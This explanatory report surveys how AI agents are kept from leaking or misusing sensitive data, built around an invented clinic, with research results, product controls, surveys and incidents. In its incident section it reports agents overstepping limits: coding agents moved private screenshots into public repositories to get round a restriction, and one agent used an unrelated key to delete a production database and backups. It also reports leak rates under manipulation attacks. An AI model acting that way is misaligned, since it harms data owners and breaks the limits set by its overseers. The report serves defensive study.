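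The researchers argue that this kind of rewriting can only remove information. But the rejected draft still mentions the appointments, so Alex's privacy depends on the checking model again. The researchers acknowledge that a cleverly worded reply could get past the model and have not established how often that would happen under attack.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) limits the model's role more tightly. Its system, FlowSeal, labels records to show who owns them, and software outside the agent intercepts every attempt to write or share. When a release needs judgement, a separate model compares the proposed text with the protected records, without seeing the conversation, which may contain attempts to manipulate the agent. The agent can't skip this check, though the separate model can still misjudge a paraphrase. Across eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal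 leaked between 0% and 3.3% of protected items. Its utility on ordinary tasks was 72.4%, compared with 75.9% for the best prompt-based defence.

### Harmless records that add up

Label tracking has a more basic gap when records are sensitive only in combination. Suppose the clinic's diary shows that Amina visits room 4 every Tuesday, and a staff list shows that room 4 belongs to Dr Berg, a psychiatrist. Both records are labelled Public, and max(Public, Public) is Public, so an agent could tell anyone that Amina sees a psychiatrist weekly, even though the tracking worked correctly.

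Database researchers knew this problem before AI agents existed as the inference problem, and intelligence analysts knew it as the mosaic theory. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) recounts that in 1951 most of a classified order of battle, the list of a country's military units, could be reproduced from public sources alone. With AI agents, the pieces may also be in different systems. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), several agents each hold harmless data. For example, one may hold the number of a customer who bought a blood pressure monitor, and another the name that belongs to that number. Someone who questions the agents in turn can infer a health condition.

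*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) defines a "compositional privacy harm" as one caused by a chain of steps that are each lawful alone and necessary for the harm. The chain as a whole must also carry information out of the setting where the person shared it, with a real effect on that person. A reviewer can therefore approve every step correctly and the harm can still occur. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of agent privacy, concludes that controls on single steps address this kind of disclosure least.

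The clinic can write rules for combinations it foresees. Agenra's labels keep a set of categories, so a rule could mark anything that draws on both "diary" and "room list" as Confidential. But 40 kinds of record make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and someone has to recognise the dangerous ones. Knowledge from outside the clinic, such as a psychiatrist's public web page, can complete a combination that no internal rule covers.

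### Memory that lasts beyond the task

Many agents now keep notes from one session to the next, so harmless facts have much longer to combine into something sensitive. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. The agent later finds a directory entry showing that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. When the user asks for a packing list for the appointment, the agent may mention the counselling. No filter could have recognised the date as sensitive when the agent stored it, because the agent had not yet seen the directory entry.

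Their benchmark, MemJoin, has 288 invented cases like this. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered each request three times using one of six memory systems, and was told not to volunteer private facts. It disclosed the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the system, and in 22.9% when it received the full history. Yang and colleagues counted a case only if at least two of the three answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date, so counting partial disclosures would raise these figures.

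LangMem had the lowest overall disclosure rate of the memory systems, but much of its apparent privacy came from losing information or failing to retrieve it, which could also make an assistant less useful. It supplied all the necessary facts in only 60% of runs. In those runs, the model disclosed the secret 13.8% of the time, compared with 14.4% for A-Mem, the system with the highest overall rate.

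Shared memory adds the question of who is asking. *GateMem* (2026) tests assistants that serve many people in a hospital, office, school or household, with 2,218 test questions. In one scenario, a patient's relative may learn the time of an appointment but not the test results. The benchmark combines three measures into one score:

score = *U* × (1 − *A*) × (1 − *F*)

*U* is the share of legitimate requests that the assistant answers properly, *A* is the share of access-control tests it fails, and *F* is the share of tests in which it fails to treat deleted information as forgotten. An assistant with *U* = 0.9 and failure rates of 0.2 on both other measures would score only 0.58. No method did well on all three. Giving the model the entire history often produced the best score but used a lot of computing. Memory systems that used less computing still revealed forbidden or deleted facts.

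Giving agents separate memories is a cruder safeguard, but it doesn't rely on the model to withhold information. Palumbo and colleagues split one personal assistant into four agents, for private life, the manager, the project team and outside clients. Each agent has its own files, and agents can question each other in only four of the twelve possible directions. The client agent can't reveal a medical appointment it has never stored. However, the private agent still holds everything and has to answer questions from the manager's agent.

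Memory also complicates Amina's change of psychiatrist. An administrator can easily remove Dr Berg from the access list, but his agent may have kept a summary of the notes from an earlier session, which the chart system does not control. The clinic would have to find and delete that copy separately. GateMem's deletion test would not confirm the deletion, because it checks whether an assistant reveals deleted facts, not whether they remain in its databases.

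## Experiments in which a model writes the rules or labels

A policy engine needs rules in its own language and a label on every record. Most organisations have neither, because their policies are written in ordinary English and their records may carry little more than a title and a type. If the clinic held 200,000 documents and a clerk needed a minute to label each one, labelling them all would take more than 3,300 hours, or about two years of full-time work. A language model could label the documents much faster and also translate the written policy into code. Fixed software would then use the code and labels to decide individual requests, without involving a model.

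The model's judgement would still determine many of those decisions, because the model would already have written the rules or labels they depend on. A wrong label also does more lasting damage than a wrong answer, since it affects every request for that record until someone corrects it.

### Labels for a clinic's documents

Thornton and colleagues tested this shortcut in October with the gate described earlier, which checks each requester's role and assignments. They invented a clinic with 105 documents of 21 types, such as lab reports, insurance claims and salary letters. The 24 requesters were ten patients, four doctors, four nurses, two billing specialists, two human-resources managers and two IT contractors. Pairing every requester with every document gives 2,520 possible accesses. The hand-written policy permitted 259 of them and prohibited the other 2,261, and the gate decided all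 of them correctly. This shows only that the software follows its policy, so any later error must come from a label.

Six models then wrote the labels, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. Each model received a document's title, type, subject and full text, along with definitions of the sensitivity tiers and roles. The instructions were to assign the minimum necessary roles, with some general rules such as sending financial records to billing staff and restricting mental-health records to doctors. In the table, a match means the model's label was identical to the human one.

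| Model | Sensitivity matched | Access list matched | Forbidden accesses released | Permitted accesses refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no extended reasoning | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 |
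| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 |

The models allowed 0.4% to 2.8% of the forbidden accesses and refused 10% to 39% of the permitted ones. They would probably allow more forbidden accesses in a harder test, because about 70% of those in this test involved someone in one part of the clinic seeking data from another, such as a human-resources manager asking for a lab report, and those are fairly easy to rule out.

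Exact matches with the access list were a poor guide to harm. A single extra role makes a list count as wrong, even if nobody in that role is assigned to the patient. GPT-5.4 had the fewest matches, but it also allowed the fewest forbidden accesses and refused the most permitted ones. The Claude models erred toward permitting access, adding at least twice as many roles as they left out. A clinic's choice of model to write its access lists therefore also affects how permissive its policy will be.

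Thornton and colleagues traced the cause of each violation by restoring the label's fields, one at a time, to the values a human had assigned. Every violation came from an error in the access list. Errors in the sensitivity tier caused none, mostly because they occurred on records with both clinical and financial material, which need an assignment under either tier. These errors would matter if a clinic derived its access lists from the tier.

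### Labelling the same documents again

Each model labelled the whole collection five times from identical inputs. Depending on the model, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed between runs. Claude Opus 4.8 allowed 34 forbidden accesses in its best run and 57 in its worst. GPT-5.4 allowed nine every time, and the 40 decisions that changed between its runs all involved accesses the policy permitted. A clinic that labelled its records once would get a policy that depended partly on chance. If it relabelled them later, a nurse could lose access to a chart even though no one had changed a rule.

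Some of this variation may come from the sampling settings. The Claude models ran with their default settings, which can add randomness. The OpenAI models still gave inconsistent labels, even though they ran at the least random setting wherever the service allowed it.

Taking a majority vote over the five runs hardly helped. It left Claude Opus 4.8 with 33 wrongly released accesses, one fewer than its best run. Claude Sonnet 5 had 66, more than in any single run, which ranged from 46 to 64. Voting can increase the number of errors because it keeps every error that occurs in most runs. If a model wrongly opens each of three records in three of the five runs, it averages 1.8 errors per run, but the majority vote results in three.

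### Does a document show who may read it?

Thornton and colleagues conclude that the text of a document shows what it contains but doesn't determine who should receive it. A model can tell from Amina's notes that they concern mental health, but even a more capable model could not tell from the text that only Dr Berg may read them.

The experiment supports a more limited claim. The models had a short policy as well as the documents, and GPT-5.4-mini used both to reproduce 80% of the access lists. Some of the remaining errors may come from gaps in that policy. For example, a request for an insurer's approval before treatment contains both clinical and billing details. The instructions sent clinical records to clinical staff and financial records to billing staff, so two careful people could label the request differently. Because the study used a single annotator, it can't separate a model's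 mistakes from ordinary human disagreement. The unstable labels are better evidence because they come from comparing each model only with itself, but a more detailed policy might have made them more stable. The invented documents also limit the findings, since real archives contain mislabelled, incomplete and mixed files.

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), a model listed the minimum permissions, such as reading a database or sending outside email, needed for each of 600 invented office tasks. An expert labelled 60 of the tasks without seeing the model's answers, and the two disagreed on 20. The same expert then reviewed the disagreements and judged their own label wrong in ten cases, the model's wrong in eight, and two cases ambiguous. The expert had read the model's reasons before deciding, which may have favoured the model. Still, a study that treated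 this one expert's original labels as correct would have counted all 20 disagreements as model errors.

Noyan's model did worse on sensitivity, agreeing with the expert on "low", "medium" or "high" only 60% of the time. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern for labels on software tools. Agreement between OpenAI's o1 and human annotators was 0.95 overall but 0.77 for sensitivity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Thornton and colleagues found the reverse. The results probably differ because the instructions settled some answers more fully than others. The tiers in Thornton's study had definitions closely tied to the type of document, whereas "medium" has no clear boundary. Similarly, a task description largely determines which tools the task needs, but a lab report doesn't determine which clinic staff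 should see it.

Thornton and colleagues also tested models on 214 disclosures from real court cases, taking the correct answers from legal rulings instead of their own labels. The models judged, without a gate, whether HIPAA permitted each disclosure, prohibited it or did not apply. The most accurate model, GPT-5.4-mini, matched the court rulings 87.8% of the time. But only 20 of the disclosures were prohibited, and it permitted 11 of those. A model that never answered "prohibited" and got everything else right would have scored 90.7%. Twenty cases is a small sample, and each model judged them only once, but a missing local policy can't explain these errors, because HIPAA is a public law.

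### An 88-rule medical policy in Cedar

Translating a policy avoids part of this problem, because a person has already decided what the rules should be. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (June 2026), Mondl, Maisel and Brock of the company Sondera translated the 88-rule synthetic medical policy for which Hong and colleagues had written checks by hand. Those checks covered 23 of the rules.

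Software first turned the agent's tool definitions into a Cedar schema, which lists the actions and fields that rules may mention. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then drafted rules from the policy and the agent's instructions. Two critics examined each draft:

- The "hard critic" was ordinary software. It looked for syntax errors, unknown fields, contradictions and rules with no effect.
- The "soft critic" was a pair of calls to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged whether the code kept the meaning of the policy.

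The generator revised its draft in response to feedback. Mondl and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy further constraints from the earlier study's software, so the final rules were not purely a translation of the policy. They then replayed recorded agent runs and counted those in which Cedar would have blocked at least one call.

| Recorded runs | All runs blocked | Blocked among runs that attempted a write |
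|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, agent writes its own web requests | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary tasks, separate tools | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary tasks, separate tools and hand-written checks | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 |
| Manipulative user, agent writes its own web requests | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 |
| Manipulative user, separate tools | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 |
| Manipulative user, separate tools and hand-written checks | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 |

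The rules hardly distinguished between ordinary tasks and those with a manipulative user. When the agent tried to write to a patient's record, Cedar blocked 253 of 259 runs on ordinary tasks and all 99 with a manipulative user. Mondl and colleagues interpret the high block rates as broad coverage, since the new rules caught violations that the 23 hand-written checks missed, but rules that refuse almost everything would produce the same figures.

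The main cause of the blocking may be two rules that refuse any write until the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed. Each fired 416 times. A hospital might well want such a rule, and in live use a refused agent could ask for confirmation and try again. An agent in a recorded run can't do that, so the block rate may overstate how much work the rules would prevent. The study measured how much of the policy the rules covered but did not test whether agents could still finish their tasks, so whether the rules block too much remains unresolved.

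Cedar affected reading too. In Mondl and colleagues' totals for separate tools on ordinary tasks, it blocked 94 of the 216 runs that attempted no write, which contradicts their statement that such runs can't be blocked. One possible cause is a rule that refuses every further tool call after a tool reports an error. Under the policy, the agent should stop and report the failure, but it should also offer safe next steps, which might require another call.

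The published rules show some other problems that the critics let through or could not detect:

- A constraint copied from the earlier study's software rejects any order for a test or service whose priority is not "stat", meaning immediate. The written policy says that the agent must not mark an order urgent unless the user asks. With both rules in force, a doctor's agent could not place an order marked "routine".
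- The base rule permits every action that no other rule forbids. This cancels Cedar's default denial, so any prohibition that the model forgets to write leaves the action open.
- The code covers two of the seven privacy rules. The other five mostly concern what the agent writes in its replies, such as pasting full records or helping to re-identify a patient. One of the two that it does cover requires the stated purpose to be "patient care", but the agent supplies that text itself.

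### How often a translation keeps the meaning

A hard critic can reject malformed code, but valid code may still express the wrong policy. In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (September 2026) asked models to write Cedar policies for 375 invented scenarios. Symbolic checks specified which requests each policy had to allow and which it had to refuse. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar in 98% of scenarios and Claude Opus 5 in all of them, but their policies passed every check in only 34% and 31% of scenarios, respectively.

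One scenario shows how such errors arise. Finance managers may issue payments only during business hours. The invoice must also be approved, unless the manager is on the corporate network. A natural translation puts the network exception in a separate permission. That permission lifts the restriction on hours as well as the one on invoices, so managers on the network can issue payments at midnight. The clinic's emergency rule could go wrong in the same way.

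A small model trained on Cedar examples passed every check in 43% of scenarios. This rose to 64% when Zhou and colleagues told it which checks it had failed and showed it a request that its policy decided wrongly. Telling it only that it had failed raised the original figure by two percentage points. Further training on 1,024 cases from one invented organisation raised its success rate on new combinations of that organisation's rules from 8% to 95%. A real organisation would need about as many examples, and someone would have to verify them. The checks in this study also came from an automated pipeline, so a "correct" policy is one that agrees with the pipeline's interpretation of the English.

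No solver can verify that reading. In *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer settles the reading in small pieces before the model writes any policy. Their example is a music app where band members may download tracks. One reading gives each user a role called "band member", which would let a member of any band download the album. The intended reading checks whether the user belongs to the band that made the album. If the reviewer accepts the wrong vocabulary, every later check uses it and passes. The system also asks whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the question that the clinic's organisation rule left open for Dr Chen. On 200 cases with independently written answers, the resulting policy was equivalent to the correct one in 89%, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly. The reviewer can be a person or another model, and a model could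 repeat the misunderstanding it is supposed to catch.

Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, measured how much work a human reviewer might have. In their system, released in November, a model fills in a fixed template for each sentence of a policy, and a compiler that uses no model turns the templates into rules. Other software translates each rule back into English, and a second model call compares it with the original sentence. The system faithfully translated 95.7% of 714 sentences from public requirements documents. The check sent 10.5% of the sentences to a person and caught 26 of the 31 errors. A reviewer would read about 75 sentences, most of them translated correctly, and five errors would remain.

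The same outputs matched one annotator's rules word for word for only 44.5% of the sentences. Many mismatches were harmless, such as "appointment_detail" instead of "appointment_details", which is another reason to be careful with scores based on exact agreement. However, the researchers judged faithfulness themselves, with help from a language model, though they didn't know which system had produced each output.

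At a success rate of 95.7% per sentence, a 20-sentence policy would be translated entirely faithfully only about 42% of the time if errors were independent. Enforcement can also lose conditions that the translation kept. The access-control software that Habib and colleagues used can't test conditions such as "until registration closes", and 98 of the 715 permissions had such a condition. Their standard export would grant those permissions at all times, so they recommend a stricter version that leaves them out and lists them for the application to check.

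### Policies that stay in English

Some systems have a model apply the written policy directly instead of translating it into code. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) had a model extract rules from the design documents of two real company systems, one for human resources and one for security operations. Software combined the rules with examples to make a prompt, which a second model used to judge whether the agent's inputs and outputs were allowed.

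Extraction was the weakest step. OpenAI's o1 found 53% of the human-resources rules and 19% of the security rules that engineers had identified, and the other three models found less than 18% of either. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. With finished prompts, GPT-4o classified inputs and outputs correctly in 68% to 73% of tests. One model might therefore miss some of the organisation's rules, and another might misapply the rest. Cedar would at least apply the finished rules consistently.

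Security engineers could approve a prompt, reject it or request changes. Kholkar and Ahuja report that both prompts went into use after minimal changes. This kind of review is more likely to catch a wrong rule than a missing one, because a missing rule isn't in the text the engineers read.

*Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance* (Al Mandalawi et al., 2025) instead had a model judge each request for data against the written policies. Gemini 2.0 Flash could approve a request, deny it or approve it with conditions. It chose correctly in 10 of 14 invented cases. Fixed rules written by people then corrected three more, including a request to share data with a third party without an agreement. The paper reports that the model wrongly approved three of the five requests it should have denied, but its breakdown shows that these approvals had conditions, which is a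 milder error. Fourteen cases are too few to estimate the overall error rate reliably. As in *ActGov*, the fixed rules depended on facts that the model had extracted, such as whether a request stated a purpose.

### Who may write a rule

Thornton and colleagues recommend that a model draft the descriptive labels and that an accountable person or body approve the access lists. They have not tested this arrangement. At the clinic, it might look like this:

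| Task | What a model can draft | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Label a new document | Its type and sensitivity | Records staff, who check samples and doubtful cases |
| Choose who may read each type of document | Cases that the current policy doesn't cover | The privacy official |
| Reserve Amina's notes for Dr Berg | The wording of the rule | The privacy official, after hearing from Amina and Dr Berg |
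| Translate the policy into Cedar | The code and some test requests | An engineer checks the code, and the privacy official checks the results |
| Let the emergency rule lift a restriction | A list of the accesses that would change | The medical director and the privacy official |

An engineer can verify that a Cedar rule matches the policy written in English, but usually has no authority to decide which facts about an employee a manager may see. If Amina complains that the wrong person read her notes, someone has to be able to explain why the rule existed and change it.

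Nine different access lists covered all 105 documents in Thornton and colleagues' clinic. People can't approve 200,000 lists one at a time, but a privacy official could approve one for each type of document and handle exceptions such as Amina's separately. Access would then depend more on a document's type, so the clinic should take the type from the system that created the document where it can, and use a model to assign it only when a file arrives without one.

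Models can also help find missing rules. Noyan had one model invent plausible tasks for six departments without seeing the list of permissions, then compared the permissions those tasks needed with what each department had and found 46 mismatches. In some cases the policy was too narrow, because three departments that regularly received outside email had no permission to read it. In others the task should have gone through a different department or database. After Noyan revised the policy and generated the tasks again, three mismatches remained. Permitting more always reduces mismatches, which explains part of the drop, so someone with authority has to consider each proposed expansion.

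Reviewers can easily approve a plausible draft without checking it properly. To avoid this, Noyan's expert labelled tasks before seeing the model's answers, and the clinic could do the same with a random sample of its records. The clinic should also keep the approved labels when it changes models. If a new model proposes different labels, software can work out which accesses would change and send only those to the privacy official.

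## What surveys, incidents and official guidance show about agents in use

Once the clinic's privacy official has approved a rule, a product has to apply it. Salesforce, Amazon and Microsoft already sell layered controls for agents and document what each control checks. It is harder to find out how well these controls work in daily use, because security vendors pay for most of the surveys and only some failures become public.

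### How three products layer their rules

Salesforce puts its rules in the data platform that its agent searches. Following *Set Object and Record Access Policies for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, an administrator writes two general policies and four narrow ones. The general policies give every user of the agent access to the "Search Query" and "Record View" objects. The narrow ones deny access to any record in those objects that doesn't carry the current user's ID. Judging by their names, the objects hold people's past searches and the records they opened, so the narrow policies would stop Dr Lind's agent from finding out that Dr Berg had searched for Amina.

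The software only compares two IDs, which needs no judgement. But Salesforce tells administrators to write further policies for any new object created from these two objects, which implies that the denials don't carry over to copies.

Amazon's AgentCore checks tool calls at the gateway described earlier and blocks anything that its Cedar rules don't permit. Even with this default, AWS sees a reason to write a separate rule prohibiting sensitive results, because someone might later add a broad permission that covers them by mistake.

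According to AWS, the engine can either enforce its decisions or only log them, so the clinic could test a new rule before enforcing it, as Kaptein and colleagues recommend. Until someone turned on enforcement, though, the agent would still get the notes even when the engine logged "deny" for a forbidden request.

AgentCore rules can also depend on a content filter. The consultancy Classmethod tested this in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*. The filter scored each request from 0 to 1, and the rule compared that score with a threshold. As with *ActGov*, such a rule is only as reliable as the score.

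Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Office programs, has more layers. Microsoft describes checks both on what Copilot reads and on what it writes:

1. Copilot draws on organisational data that the user already has permission to view.
2. Encryption can give a user the right to view a document without the right to copy text from it, which Microsoft calls EXTRACT. Copilot won't summarise such a document, but it can offer a link.
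3. A data loss prevention policy, which blocks specified uses of sensitive content, can stop Copilot from summarising files and emails with particular labels, whether or not they are encrypted.
4. New text inherits the highest-priority label among its sources. If Copilot can't apply that label to the destination, it doesn't insert the text.

The last step is a commercial form of the label tracking that researchers have tested. Microsoft lists several of its gaps. A label on a Teams workspace or SharePoint site doesn't pass to the items inside, so a summary of messages from a "Confidential" team shows no label. Copilot doesn't recognise the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats, and its chat tool ignores labels on data from outside sources connected through plugins. The label on a meeting invitation covers the body but not the time or the recipients. If Dr Berg invited Amina to a weekly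 meeting, a colleague with access to his calendar might learn the meeting time and her name from unlabelled data.

Channel Agent, which answers questions in a shared Teams channel, has a larger gap. It checks whether the person asking (the sender, in the terms of contextual integrity) may extract text from a document, but not whether everyone else in the channel (the recipients) may open it. If Dr Berg asked about Amina in a channel that included the billing clerk, the clerk could read the answer. Microsoft warns the person asking, and administrators can switch the agent off, but a data loss prevention policy can't stop it from summarising labelled files.

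Layers can also interfere with each other. One label setting stops Office programs from sending a document's content to connected services, including Copilot. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) reports that Microsoft has extended this block to more services, which stops some protective features from working. For example, classic Outlook can no longer check a labelled message against data loss prevention rules before the user sends it, because that check also requires reading the content.

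Copilot checks the user's own permissions before applying its other checks, and those permissions are often too broad. John (2026) reports in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that employees can often open far more than anyone intended through company-wide sites, public links and group memberships that nobody has reviewed in years. Few people used to search through all of that because it took so long.

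### Surveys of what organisations enforce

Delinea, which sells access controls for people, machines and AI agents, ran the largest recent survey on this subject (Delinea, 2026). It surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries. All worked for organisations that use AI and have at least 500 staff, so the results are weak evidence about a small clinic.

According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, 99.7% of surveyed leaders said their organisation had a formal policy on what data AI tools and agents may access. About 51% said their organisation checked AI access against policy in real time, and 42% had no automatic way to remove an agent's access when a session ended.

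In its announcement, Delinea recommends authorising AI access at the moment of action, which is what its product does. The figures may still be accurate, but the company has a reason to ask questions that reveal a gap. The announcement also omits the wording of the questions, so "checks access in real time" could describe a gateway that blocks a forbidden call or a monitor that records the call and lets it through.

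The figure for formal policies is especially doubtful because it means that only about seven of the 2,254 leaders didn't report having one. In Cloud Security Alliance's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 37% of security leaders said their organisation had a formal AI policy. Delinea excluded smaller organisations and those without AI, and some of its respondents may have counted a general data policy that also covers AI. Even in Delinea's survey, only 57% said their policies were documented and enforced well enough for them to know which data AI tools could use.

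Other surveys found less checking at the moment of action. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) surveyed IT and security leaders about agents, while Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), which is branded by the security company Netskope, covered AI security in general. Delinea had asked a similar question earlier in the year for its *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026).

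| Survey | What respondents said their organisation does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Delinea, September | Checks AI access against policy in real time | 51% |
| Cequence Security, August | Evaluates an agent's authorisation when it attempts an action | 34% |
| Delinea, earlier in 2026 | Validates use by AI and machine accounts in real time | 30% |
| Cybersecurity Insiders | Enforces AI security at the point of action | 23% |

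A random sample the size of Delinea's would have a margin of error of only about two percentage points, so the wide spread probably comes from differences in who answered and what the questions meant. Cybersecurity Insiders' own figures show similar variation, with 23% of organisations enforcing AI security at the point of action but only 7% having reached "advanced maturity" with real-time policy enforcement. The surveys consistently show that many organisations rely on permissions set earlier, but they don't establish how many.

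None of these surveys is independent of companies that sell security software. The least commercial is *The AI Security Gap*, a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff. In it, 90% of respondents believed that employees in their organisation used AI, and ISACA concluded that controls were uneven and sometimes untested. That fits the vendors' general account, but the poll covers every kind of AI use, so it can't confirm Delinea's 51%.

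In Delinea's survey, 87% of IT leaders said an AI tool or agent had accessed sensitive data beyond its intended scope in the past year. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l'IA l'accès aux données sensibles ?* reports that about three quarters of them, or roughly 65% of all the leaders surveyed, had confirmed it. The rest of that 87% suspected it.

Neither figure is a failure rate. The survey counts an organisation once, whether its agents overstepped one time or a thousand times. Suppose that one agent task in 5,000 went out of scope, independently of the others. An organisation that ran 10,000 tasks a year would then have a chance of

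1 − (1 − 1/5,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

of seeing at least one case. Nearly the same survey result could come from agents that went wrong in half their tasks. Organisations with good logs will also notice more violations than those without, so a higher number can be a sign of better monitoring.

The findings about identity and leftover access are easier to interpret because they concern how systems are set up. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes a January survey of 228 IT and security professionals. In it, 43% said their organisation ran agents under shared or generic accounts, 36% said it gave agents their own identities, and 31% said it ran them under a human user's identity. Respondents could report several methods. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* reports from the same survey that 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell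 agents' actions from people's. Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent* discloses that Aembit, which sells access management for software and agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

Without separate identities, the clinic's privacy official could not tell which person to discipline or which agent to correct. Delinea found that only 36% of IT leaders could always trace sensitive access by AI to the person who had authorised it.

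Leftover access would be just as serious when Amina changes doctors. Revoking an agent's credentials may not be enough to stop it. Some organisations in Delinea's survey could revoke credentials at once but needed longer to end the agent's session, and the agent could keep working in the meantime.

Written rules also fail when staff go around them. In a Delinea survey, 76% of employees said they had bypassed the approval process for using AI on work systems, and 60% said they had felt pressure to use AI on sensitive data without being sure they were allowed to.

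### Incidents and the layer that failed

Published incidents can show how a control failed but not how often. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Nobody reports how many tasks agents completed harmlessly, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from these cases. Companies also have reasons to keep their failures quiet, and security vendors such as Cyera have reasons to publicise them.

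**Confidential emails in Copilot.** On 21 January 2026, Microsoft identified a code error in Copilot Chat that let the assistant pick up emails labelled confidential from users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. Organisations had set data loss prevention policies to keep such emails out of the assistant's summaries. Inbox emails were unaffected, but sent messages often quote them.

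In this case the label layer failed but the permission layer worked. Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, according to BBC reporting cited in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026). NHS England, where a notice about the fault appeared on an IT support dashboard, said that the emails had remained available only to their authors and that no patient data had been exposed. Microsoft has since fixed the fault.

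The harm was probably small, but the cause matters for anyone who relies on software to enforce fixed rules. The rule was precise and no model had to interpret it, but the code didn't apply it in two folders. Unlike a model's occasional misjudgement, such an error can repeat for every affected user until someone finds it. A test with one labelled email in each folder might have caught it, and the clinic could run that test after every update.

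In October, the security company Glow reported that coding agents had exposed more than 13,000 private screenshots from over 300 organisations. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* explains that developers often attach screenshots to a proposed code change so that reviewers can see its effect. People can do this through GitHub's website, but the command-line tool that agents use had no such feature for private repositories. Some agents therefore put the images in a public repository, where anyone could see them, and linked to them.

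Nobody had to attack or trick these agents. In the reasoning Glow published, one agent recognised that the original repository was private and created a public one because the images wouldn't display otherwise. Some agents saved the workaround as a reusable instruction, and many then used it for every task.

The private repositories' access rules still worked, but nothing checked where the data could go next. Organisations would have had trouble adding such a check, because 93% of the cases involved repositories under a developer's username instead of the company's account. Label tracking could have caught the upload if the agent's software had marked each screenshot as private and intercepted the command. A simpler measure would be to stop agents from creating public repositories, although an agent could still use one that already existed.

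Clubic relays Delinea's account of an April incident at a company called PocketOS. A coding agent working in a test environment hit a credential error. It then found an access key unrelated to its task and used it to delete the company's production database and backups in nine seconds.

The agent in this case deleted data, but an agent could just as easily use a stray key to read records. The failure was in the user layer. The key gave its holder control over production data, and the system that accepted it had no information about the agent's task. Keeping the key out of the agent's reach would have prevented the deletion, and requiring separate credentials for the database and its backups could have limited it.

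Permission to read a whole file can cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that read entire configuration files in ten separate sessions and exposed production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. Earlier warnings had no effect on later sessions. As with the clinic's mixed billing documents, the remedy is to store the sensitive part separately.

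The most common failure may occur when an agent is working correctly. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that monitors agents, told John he had seen many cases in which agents revealed material information to employees who should not have had access. He gave no count, and his company sells a remedy, but his account fits the way Copilot works. Copilot follows the user's permissions, so if an old group membership lets the billing clerk open a folder of psychiatric letters, Copilot will search that folder for her too.

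In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, the security chief of the data-access company Immuta, argues that an agent should count as a less trusted identity and should not inherit all of its user's access. He suggests that buyers ask a vendor to demonstrate what happens when an authorised agent requests data that its task doesn't need. The test is useful because many products will pass the easier one, in which the agent has no authorisation at all. Scott also concedes that a security chief may not know which data suits a given task, and that the people responsible for the data have to supply that knowledge.

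### What official bodies ask for

On 1 May 2026, cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; announced in CISA, 2026). The agencies tell organisations never to give AI agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

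Taken literally, this rules out the example clinic's use of an agent, because reading Amina's chart is a sensitive task. Many organisations already exceed that limit. In Delinea's survey, AI tools access data including customer records, employee information and financial data. The agencies seem to expect this, since much of their guidance explains how to control agents that handle payments, contracts and account information.

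Their recommendations combine measures that software can apply exactly with others that need judgement. The right-hand column below applies the distinction to the clinic.

| Recommendation | What software can do | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Check authorisation centrally for each request | Refuse Dr Berg's agent as soon as his access ends | Whether the access list is right |
| Limit privileges to the minimum for the task | Enforce a limit on which records the agent can fetch | Which records a cardiology summary needs |
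| Let designers or operators, not the agent, decide when a person must approve | Pause every email that leaves the clinic | Which actions are serious enough to pause |
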